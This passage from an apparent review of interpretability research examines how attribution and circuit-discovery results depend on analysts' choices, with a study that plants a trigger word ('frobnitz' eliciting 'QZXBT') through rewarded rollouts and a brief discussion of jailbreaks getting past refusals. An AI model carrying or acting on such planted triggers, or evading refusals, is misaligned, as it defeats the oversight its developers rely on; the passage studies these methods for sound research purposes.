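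To rank features, Habibi and colleagues used another comparison, between an example's effect on each feature and the effects of the other 199 examples. By this measure, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog had its most unusual effect on a feature for violent scenes, whose weight rose by 0.298. The same example had a much larger absolute effect, 0.944, on a feature for trivia and everyday requests, which ranked tenth. It also moved a feature for fraud and hoaxes towards refusal by 0.463, but that feature's standardised score was negative because most other examples moved it further.

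To check the method, Habibi and colleagues looked for examples whose main effect fell on the wrong features, removed them and fine-tuned the model again. A language model then judged the answers to 200 prompts:

| Model | Correctly refused or answered |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% |
| After all 200 examples | 79.5% |
| After automatic removal of flagged examples | 80.0% |
| After removal by people who reviewed the flagged examples | 84.0% |

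The best result was 4.5 percentage points above full fine-tuning, or nine prompts out of 200, and it was still below the original model. Fine-tuning made the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the removals reduced the refusals of harmless requests. However, Habibi and colleagues did not remove an equal number of random examples for comparison. The removals also made the training set smaller and changed its balance between refusals and helpful answers, and these changes might have helped no matter which examples they removed.

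They also trained each version with only one seed. By Chen and colleagues' way of counting, one run of each recipe can't establish that the recipes differ, because two runs with different scores never overlap.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for its source

A stronger test is to plant a behaviour with a known source and see whether attribution methods find that source. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) released BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for running this test in reinforcement learning. The training examples there are rollouts, which are answers the model generates during training.

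Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Supervised training on ten examples introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known source.

Retraining supports this, although the evidence comes from an earlier, similar experiment in which the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the rewarded rollouts reduced the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not reduce it on any seed. Habibi and colleagues lacked this control. The effect is relative to the supervised starting model, which had already learned some of the behaviour. On one seed, the model still produced the word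 on about 65% of test prompts after retraining without the rewarded rollouts.

The attribution methods performed much worse. Nautiyal first used them to rank rollouts by the gradient of their training step. The targeted methods identified rewarded rollouts with 38% to 42% precision, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size alone, without reference to "QZXBT", gave 42%, 40% and 39% on the three seeds. GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts whose rewards differ, and the bonus created such differences, so steps with rewarded rollouts had larger gradients. Among the steps that had trained the model during the bonus period, every method was close to chance. All rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so this analysis could not have distinguished between rollouts in the same step.

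Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each rollout separately. These were new rollouts from saved checkpoints, because the logs had not kept the original text. The test was whether a method ranked rollouts that contained "QZXBT" above others from the same prompt. At these checkpoints most answers contained the word, so the ones without it were unusual text for the model. Simply ranking rollouts by how probable the model found them did at least as well as every gradient method. After a correction for this, the area under the ROC curve was as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

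| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

On seed 0, only the size of the gradient distinguished the rollouts, while on seed 1 only its direction did. A researcher who had trained one network would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on the seed. When Nautiyal generated a new batch of rollouts from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not reliably different from chance. The confidence intervals gave no indication that this could happen, because they covered only the variation within one batch.

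The strength of the behaviour varied too. With identical settings, the final networks produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of the 20 test prompts.

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone with a target gradient for the behaviour. With a target built from places where the model had actually used the word, the cosine similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With a target built from answers in which Nautiyal had put the word at the start, it was close to zero on two seeds and −0.11 on the third. The gradient of the whole rollout probably hides this signal because the word makes up only a few of its tokens. That suggests attributing behaviours to passages instead of whole answers, but a behaviour such as flattery, which can run through a whole answer, may have no such passage.

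## How much conclusions change with the analyst's choices

A researcher looking for a circuit has to choose the replacement values, the prompts, the metric and the search method, and another researcher could reasonably make each choice differently. Several studies have measured how much the results change when more than one of these choices changes.

### How a circuit's score depends on the test

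In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested circuits that other researchers had published, changing only the test method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. For example, some studies replaced a component's whole output, while others replaced only what one component sends to another.

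Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several variations:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Using resampled activations instead of means lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified for each head lowered it.
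- Computing the mean activations from more prompts raised it.
- Averaging the percentages for individual prompts, instead of dividing one average logit difference by the other, raised it substantially.

The version closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed ablates connections at specified positions. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

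The order of averaging and dividing matters most when the full model's logit difference is close to zero on some prompts. If it is 0.1 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.4, dividing first gives that prompt a score of 400% in the average. Some real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Testing connections does not always give a higher score than testing components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the connections that appeared in all five conditions were 12% to 62% accurate on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept all the other outgoing connections of those components, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

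The lowest possible score depends on the replacement too. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing everything in the model with mean activations gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing everything with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because the model then named the other sport.

Miller and colleagues also explained a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues, whose algorithm had recovered compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but poorly when it used activations from altered prompts. In one of these models, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Zeros destroy this information while activations from another prompt preserve it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Conmy and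 colleagues had scored both versions against the list of connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the list that matched the altered prompts, all three algorithms they tried recovered the circuits perfectly.

### Choosing between two circuits

These changes would matter less if they raised or lowered every circuit's score together. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the ranking of circuits stays the same. They made many circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of known circuits for others. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model. They also measured how well it reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts (or, in the task of choosing a later year, how often it answered correctly). The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the worse answers got the better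 score.

| Task | Resampled activations | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Geng and colleagues always used resampled activations to measure the answers, so the comparison favours resampling. The table shows that the ranking depends on the replacement, but not that resampling gives the truer ranking.

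Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison on circuits found by four automatic methods. Even with resampling in both measurements, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These mistakes were mostly minor, since the two circuits' answers differed by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

The researchers think that replacing activations outside a circuit disturbs the components inside it, and disturbs some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and restored the original activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking when restored, including on new prompts. But they tried up to 50 sets per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

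### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With the gradient approximation EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by randomly sampling the original prompts with replacement, and used each to find a circuit. Pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, where 1 means identical connections. The average was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrases. These averages don't all cover the same tasks, because they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Over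 the five combinations of model and task that all three cover, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that circuits withstand changes in wording better than sampling noise. This is doubtful, because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts, so the first two figures should be similar. The circuits also differed in quality: on IOI, those in Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts with the bootstrap and 15% with new prompts. The datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size or wording.

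They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task meets this threshold, and its circuit has just one connection.

Changing the method's settings also changed the circuits. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, three versions of EAP-IG gave these circuits for choosing a later year:

| Replacement and way of combining scores | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Answers that differ from the full model's |
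|---|---|---|---|
| Means, sum | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Counterfactual activations, sum | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Counterfactual activations, median | 10 | 3 | 20% |

All three circuits reproduce the model's answers about equally well, but the first and third have an overlap of only 0.086. The overlap fell as low as 0.071 on IOI, but that figure is less informative because the two circuits had six and nine connections, and both gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts.

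Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and several settings together and obtained 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for choosing a later year. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to their frequency table, or seven according to their text.

Instability due to sampling differs from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. More prompts would reduce the instability but would not help with non-identifiability. The reported results are consistent with either.

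Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a remedy for instability due to the prompts. They delete each prompt with probability $p$, find a circuit from the rest, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits. Such a component would still appear in most of the circuits after anyone added, removed or exchanged up to

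$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

prompts in the original dataset. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 5. With $p = 0.5$ it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires finding circuits from a small part of the data. The guarantee doesn't cover a change of ablation or metric.

### A grid of 15,840 specifications

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach compatible conclusions. The question arises from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, took every option from published code, and applied the grid of options to the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small.

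| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used in the search for circuits | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Source of counterfactual prompts | 4 (for five of the ablations) |
| Metric for judging circuits | 4 |
| Threshold that determines circuit size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablations don't use counterfactual prompts, so there are $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations of ablation and source, and 18,480 specifications in total. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

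A program turned every circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to claim $c$. Suppose ten specifications lead to three claims, with five, three and two specifications each. Counting each pair in both orders, $20 + 6 + 2 = 28$ of the 90 pairs agree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%.

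In Mahale's grid, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine claims. The most common claim, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. Ignoring size, 47.9% of specifications gave early layers and 43.6% gave late ones, so in about 42% of pairs, one specification gave early layers and the other gave late layers for the same behaviour.

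Mahale then compared only specifications that shared a particular choice:

| Shared choice | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Source of counterfactual prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

Two analysts who agreed on the metric would still usually make different claims. The metric explained only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the interaction between ablation and counterfactual prompts explained 78.8%, so the effect of an ablation on circuit size depended on which counterfactual prompts were used with it. Fixing both the ablation and the prompts might therefore reduce disagreement much more than fixing either one, but Mahale reports only the effect of fixing one choice at a time.

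The flip rate has its own reference distribution, which gives equal weight to every specification that produced a circuit, regardless of how often researchers use it. Discarding the other specifications also changed the mix of metrics. Comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage from removing the circuit, lost only 13 of its 3,960 specifications and made up 52% of those that remained, instead of the planned 25%.

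### How much of the disagreement is due to size

The flip rate falls to 27.5% among circuits of equal size, a larger drop than from fixing any single choice. Of the specifications, 2,492 selected 10 connections and 2,067 selected 10,000. All of the 10,000-connection circuits led to the same claim. The counts imply that this was the most common claim, and that these circuits account for two-thirds of the specifications that led to it.

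When Mahale chose 1,000 or more connections at random, they touched every component and always led to a single claim. For the largest circuits, "early layers" may therefore only be the label the program gives to a circuit spanning the whole network, which weakens the contradiction between early and late layers.

Differences in size also lower the overlap between circuits, which had a median of 4%. A circuit with 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000, and about 18% of the pairs compare circuits of these sizes.

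However, size doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When the claim names only the layers and both circuits have the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagree, above the 20% limit Mahale set in advance. For random circuits of equal size, 38.2% of pairs disagree, so the discovered circuits contain some information about where the behaviour occurs.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so. The flip rate is an average over pairs, so adding specifications that lead to the most common claim would lower it. Mahale nevertheless calls it a lower bound, because the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation.

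### Are the circuits interchangeable?

The different circuits a search returns may be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with different connections worked about equally well on one another's prompts. If the same holds for Mahale's circuits, their differences don't show that the model has several mechanisms. Claims about location would still be doubtful, because if a circuit in early layers and one in late layers work equally well, neither shows that the behaviour belongs to the part of the network that circuit occupies.

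Mahale tested the objection by checking which prompts each circuit answered correctly. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

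This test is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on about 51% of prompts, which is close to guessing between two names, and guesses don't coincide even if they come from the same mechanism. The most accurate size group was right on 95% of prompts, which leaves few errors to compare. Kappa was also low at the sizes in between, where it should be more informative. But Mahale doesn't say whether all the circuits ran on the same prompts with the same replacement values, and changing either could change a single circuit's errors.

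Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits prompt by prompt, and found that pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in models above 70 million parameters. But the circuits in these models were right on 88% to 96% of prompts from their own frequency band, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. The two studies may therefore not disagree on this measure. The transfer results are better evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, but Mahale did not test transfer.

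| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The analyst's settings | Word frequency and the sample of prompts |
| Search method | Gradient-based methods | ACDC for the main results |
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Quality of the circuits | 51% to 95% correct, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's accuracy above 70 million parameters |
| Main test | Whether circuits are right on the same prompts | Whether connections from one circuit help on other inputs |

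The search method could account for part of the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG, keeping the same number of connections as ACDC. In the larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Mahale's methods belong to the same gradient-based family as EAP-IG, so some of the circuits they found may be poor approximations rather than alternative mechanisms.

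A decisive experiment would combine the two designs. It would use Mahale's range of settings, keep only circuits that retain most of the model's accuracy, and match them for size. All of them would run on the same prompts with the same replacement values. The researcher would also run each circuit several times with different counterfactual prompts to measure how closely the runs agree. If two circuits agree as closely as repeated runs of each one do, and the connections found in only one help equally on the inputs used to find the other, they are probably interchangeable. The experiment would also need a case with two known mechanisms, such as the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules.

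Whether circuits are interchangeable may depend on which of the analyst's choices varied. Circuits found from different samples of prompts could be interchangeable even if circuits found with different ablations are not. For example, in the compiled model that Miller and colleagues studied, the circuit that omits the connection for token positions works only while something else supplies the positions.

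## Whether an attribution must state its reference

Mahale found that analysts who make different but defensible choices usually reach different conclusions about the same model. Perhaps some of them are wrong. But they may also have answered different questions, in which case "this head is responsible for 40% of the behaviour" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the question. The argument for this view has four steps:

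1. A causal attribution compares what happened with an alternative.
2. A network has no privileged "off" state that would tell us which alternative to use.
3. The eligible alternatives give different effect sizes and different rankings.
4. An attribution that names no alternative, and whose context supplies none, therefore has no definite value.

### Causes and contrasts

Most discussions of causation treat it as a relation between two things, a cause $c$ and an effect $e$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes this view as "widely assumed but seldom defended" and lists three alternatives that add a contrast. In one, inspired by Bas van Fraassen, $c$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. In another, based on Christopher Hitchcock's work, $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$. Jonathan Schaffer combined the two in 2005, so that $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$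 rather than $e^*$.

Activation patching on IOI has all four parts. A head's activation on the original prompt, rather than on the counterfactual prompt, causes the model to favour "Mary" rather than "John". The replacement value supplies $c^*$ and the logit difference supplies $e^*$. Both contrasts matter. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each and leaves "them" unchanged, it helps explain why the model chose "Mary" rather than "them", but not why it chose "Mary" rather than "John".

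In Schaffer's view, context usually supplies the contrasts that a speaker leaves out. If a doctor says that smoking caused an illness, we compare smoking cigarettes with not smoking at all, rather than with smoking a pipe.

Some philosophers deny that causation requires a comparison. According to process theories, a cause is connected to its effect by a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, whatever would have happened otherwise. In interpretability, the quick estimate described in the first section, usually called direct logit attribution, seems to fit this description. It is the dot product of a head's output $A(x)$ with the vector $d$ for "Mary" minus "John", and it needs only one run of the model, without replacing anything. If the product is 2, the head added 2 to the logit difference before normalisation.

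However, this calculation contains a reference of zero:

$$d \cdot A(x) = d \cdot A(x) - d \cdot 0.$$

The attribution $d \cdot A(x)$ gives the change that would result from setting the head's output $A(x)$ to zero while holding the final normalisation and every later component fixed. Measuring from the head's mean output $\mu$ instead gives $d \cdot (A(x) - \mu)$. If $d \cdot A(x)$ is 2 on every prompt, the head scores 2 by the first measure and 0 by the second.

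A defender could reply that zero is not a choice here. The residual stream is a sum, and the head's output is one of its terms. But there is more than one way to divide the same sum into terms. In GPT-2, a head reads a vector $z_j$ at each position $j$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_V$ and adds a constant vector $b_V$. It then averages the results using its attention weights $\alpha_j$ and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$. Because the attention weights sum to 1,

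$$A(x) = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j (W_V z_j + b_V) = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j W_V z_j + W_O b_V.$$

The last term is the same on every input. We could set $b_V$ to zero and add $W_O b_V$ to the constant that the attention layer already adds after combining its heads. The model's output would not change, but the head's direct logit attribution would change by $-d \cdot W_O b_V$. If $d \cdot W_O b_V$ were 2, an attribution of 2 would drop to 0, although the head moves the same information as before. The differences $A(x) - \mu$ and $A(x) - A(x')$ would stay the same because the constant cancels.

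Attributing a single logit to components is arbitrary in a similar way. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a head that adds 1 to every logit gets a score of 1 for "Mary" without affecting any prediction.

Direct logit attribution is therefore correct arithmetic about one way of writing the network down, and a researcher can report it as such without naming an alternative. But calling the head a cause of the answer means that the answer depended on it, and that claim requires a comparison with an alternative.

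### The case for a canonical reference

The example with $b_V$ counts against zero as a natural off state, because two networks that compute the same function can give different results when the same head is zeroed. Means, resampled activations, matched counterfactuals and optimal constants avoid this problem because they shift along with the head's output, so one of them might still be a privileged reference.

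Li and Janson make the most careful case for a canonical choice. They ask how well the model could have performed a task without the component, and argue that the wording of this question restricts the ablation. "Without the component" means that the replacement can't carry information about the input. "The model" means that nothing else in the network may change. "How well it could have performed" means that the replacement should be the one that reduces performance least, which is how optimal ablation is defined.

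This answers their question convincingly, but the question doesn't specify which prompts make up the task or how to measure performance, and the best constant depends on both. Li and Janson compare the altered model's predictions with the original model's, and mention that many researchers compare them with the correct answers instead. Suppose a component makes the model worse at the task. Replacing it moves the predictions away from the original ones, which counts as damage by the first standard, but may bring them closer to the correct answers, which counts as an improvement by the second.

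Other replacement values answer other questions, and the argument for optimal ablation doesn't show that those questions are less legitimate.

The average activation over the training data also seems a natural neutral value, because the later layers adapted to the activations they received in training. But an AI assistant is trained in several stages on different data, and the average over web text may differ from the average over conversations. This average can also remove more than the researcher intends. Replacing a head's activation on an IOI prompt with its mean over all text removes information about which name to choose, but also any information that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues took their means from sentences with the same templates, which preserves some of the information that a name should come next. Which mean is better depends on whether we want to explain the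 choice between the names or the whole prediction.

A reference can serve as a default without being privileged. Mountains have definite heights because everyone measures them from sea level, though we could have agreed on another starting point. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark sets such a convention for its own tasks by fixing the counterfactual for every prompt, so a claim about a score on that benchmark doesn't need to explain its replacement values further. The field as a whole has no such convention. When Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies, no two had used the same procedure.

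### Shares of an effect when causes interact

Geneticists face a similar problem when they use the analysis of variance to divide the differences between organisms into a share due to genes and a share due to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Richard Lewontin (1974) criticised drawing conclusions about causes from such shares. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of his work, recounts his point that the shares depend on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled".

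An example shows how much an attribution can depend on its reference. Suppose a plant grows 10 cm taller if it has a certain gene and gets fertiliser, but neither helps alone. In both fields below, the plants with the gene are no more likely than the others to get fertiliser.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with the gene | 50% | 90% |
| Plants with fertiliser | 90% | 50% |
| Average effect of the gene | 9 cm | 5 cm |
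| Share of variance due to the gene | 82% | 9% |
| Share due to fertiliser | 9% | 82% |
| Share due to their interaction | 9% | 9% |

The gene works the same way in both fields, but it accounts for most of the variation in height in field A and very little in the other field. Nearly every plant in field A gets fertiliser, so whether a plant there grows tall depends mostly on whether it has the gene.

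When the causes interact, even the average effect of the gene depends on how common fertiliser is in the field. If the gene always added 6 cm and fertiliser always added 4 cm, the shares of variance would still differ between the fields, but the effects would be the same in both, so a researcher could report them without describing the field.

Credit for a single tall plant's height can't be divided between its gene and its fertiliser, because the plant would be 10 cm shorter without the gene and also 10 cm shorter without the fertiliser. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that researchers widely accept that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, although one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. Northcott also argues, like Lewontin, that the analysis of variance is "ill-suited" to measuring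 the relative strength of causes.

We could avoid depending on a particular field if there were a canonical population. *Diversity and its causes* considers a uniform distribution of genotypes and environments, one that suits the researcher's interests, and the one that history produced. Interpretability researchers can make similar choices of prompts, using an equal mix of templates, a set written for one task, or the text on which the model trained. They also have to consider the other components, because a component can interact with those as well as with the input. In the earlier AND circuit, the average effect of one component equalled the probability that the other was present.

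Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors. If a crop grows better in one location than in another, we have found an effect of location, but we don't yet know whether the soil or the rain causes it. Similarly, if an attention head has a larger effect on one set of prompts than on another, stating which prompts we used makes the claim definite but doesn't show which property of the prompts causes the difference.

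### Components that matter under every choice

The previous sections gave many examples of effects and rankings that change with the reference. Even naming the type of replacement may not be enough to specify the reference. When Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of Gaussian noise added to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG returned different circuits. They regard changing the amount of noise as changing the experimental question.

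However, some attributions may be true for every reasonable choice of reference. In the first section's toy model, the effect of component $b$ on an English prompt was 3 when its activation was replaced with zeros, 2 with the mean and 4 with an activation from a French prompt. If these are the only eligible replacements, "$b$ raises the output by at least 2" is true even if the speaker has none of them in mind. The same three replacements gave component $a$ effects of 5, 0 and 0, so we can't say whether $a$ has any effect without choosing a replacement.

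Something similar can happen in real networks. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the first clause of IOI prompts, almost every version of their method found all three main name mover heads. But such stability may be rare. Only a handful of connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for another task.

Two methods can also give estimates of different sizes but rank the components in the same order. Erramilli used gradients to predict the results of larger interventions, and the predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.818. Multiplying all the gradient estimates by a single fitted number raised the average to 0.960. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order of the components, so a ranking based on these gradients would need less explanation than the sizes of the estimates.

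The argument's conclusion therefore needs the qualification that an attribution with no stated reference is definite only as far as the eligible alternatives agree. For $b$, every eligible alternative gives an effect between 2 and 4, so it matters which alternatives are eligible. If we allowed every possible activation, hardly any component would have a guaranteed minimum effect, because some of the alternatives would be almost identical to the original value.

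### What different claims need

How much a researcher has to state depends on the claim. The table assumes that the network and the metric are already known.

| Claim | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| "Ablating this head can change the output" | One example |
| "On this prompt, the head adds 2 to the logit difference" | The replacement value and the treatment of the other components |
| "On average, it adds 2" | The same, and the distribution of inputs |
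| "This head matters most" | The same for every rival, and a list of the rivals |
| "This head plays no part" | All the replacements, inputs and states of the other components tested |
| "Models like this one have such a head" | The same as for an average effect, and the population of models and a rule for finding the head in each |

The claim in the first row is easy to prove because one successful ablation is enough. But we learn little from it unless we describe the replacement, since we could prove it for almost any head by substituting an extreme enough value.

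The claim "this head matters most" requires a much fuller statement of its reference. Using a different replacement for another head can change the ranking even if nothing about the top head changes. The ranking also depends on which components are compared. The head with the largest individual effect may have a smaller effect than an MLP block, or than a group of three heads that compensate for one another.

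It is hard to show that a component plays no part in a behaviour. If replacing its output with one value has no effect, another value still might, and a backup head has no effect until other heads fail.

Claims about what a component represents need yet another comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on the information that produced the answer. The paper separates four properties that researchers often treat as one: information can be present in the network, a method can attribute an effect to certain components, changing those components can alter the output, and the network can use the information. To establish use, a researcher has to show that the intervention has a larger effect than a similar one that carries none of that information.

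### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to classify claims by the evidence they need. The ladder's three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from a lower rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. They illustrate the ladder with a model that refuses some harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, and let $y$ be whether the model refuses.

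- **Association:** Do the activations predict refusal? In symbols, does $p(y \mid h)$ differ from $p(y)$? If a simple classifier can predict refusal from $h$, information about refusal is available in that layer. The model may not use it.
- **Intervention:** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Here we compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$, where $do$ means that a researcher sets $h$ to $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run. A difference shows that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
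- **Counterfactual:** Suppose that a particular jailbreak $x_0$ worked. Would the model have refused that prompt if its activations had been $\tilde h$? The answer, written $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$, applies to that run and not to other prompts.

An association needs no replacement value, but it still depends on the inputs. For example, a classifier trained on violent requests and cooking questions may have learned to detect violence instead of refusal. Interventions and counterfactuals also require a choice of replacement value $\tilde h$. It is more informative to ask what the model would have done with the activation from the same request without the jailbreak than to ask whether any activation would have made it refuse, because some activation probably would have.

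Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching usually reaches only the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, intervention, and not the third, counterfactuals. In Pearl's procedure, answering a counterfactual question means inferring the hidden factors behind what happened, changing the variable of interest, and computing the result with the hidden factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that patching makes the change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps.

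This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. It is much less serious for a network, because the weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to choose output tokens determine the whole run, and a researcher can keep them all. Running the prompt again with one activation replaced then gives the counterfactual result for that replacement, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question the conditions under which patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

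The same obstacle arises when the claim is about a concept. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, we need to know which activations amount to recognising harm. Many different activations might qualify, and we can't determine which to use by running the model again.

The ladder also doesn't specify a baseline. Joshi and colleagues define a component as necessary on a particular prompt if setting its activation to zero would change the output. By that definition, a component can be necessary merely because it supplies a constant.

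### A survey of 186 claims

To find out how well researchers' language matches their evidence, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each on the rung its method can reach and the rung its wording suggests. For example, if a paper patches a head and concludes that the head "performs" the task, they place the method on the second rung and the claim on the third. They excluded one claim because it did not rest on an experiment.

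| Rungs by which the claim exceeds the method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% |

The wording therefore went beyond the method in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Lack of space does not seem to explain this, because the rate was 53% in both the abstracts and the rest of the papers. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on practical applications.

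These figures are less precise than the interval suggests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original ratings with human oversight. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where in the paper the claim appeared. When seven language models rated all the claims again with the same instructions, the share that exceeded the evidence ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and its share this time was 41.9%. All seven agreed on the rung of the wording for only 34.4% of claims. A standard measure of their agreement, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

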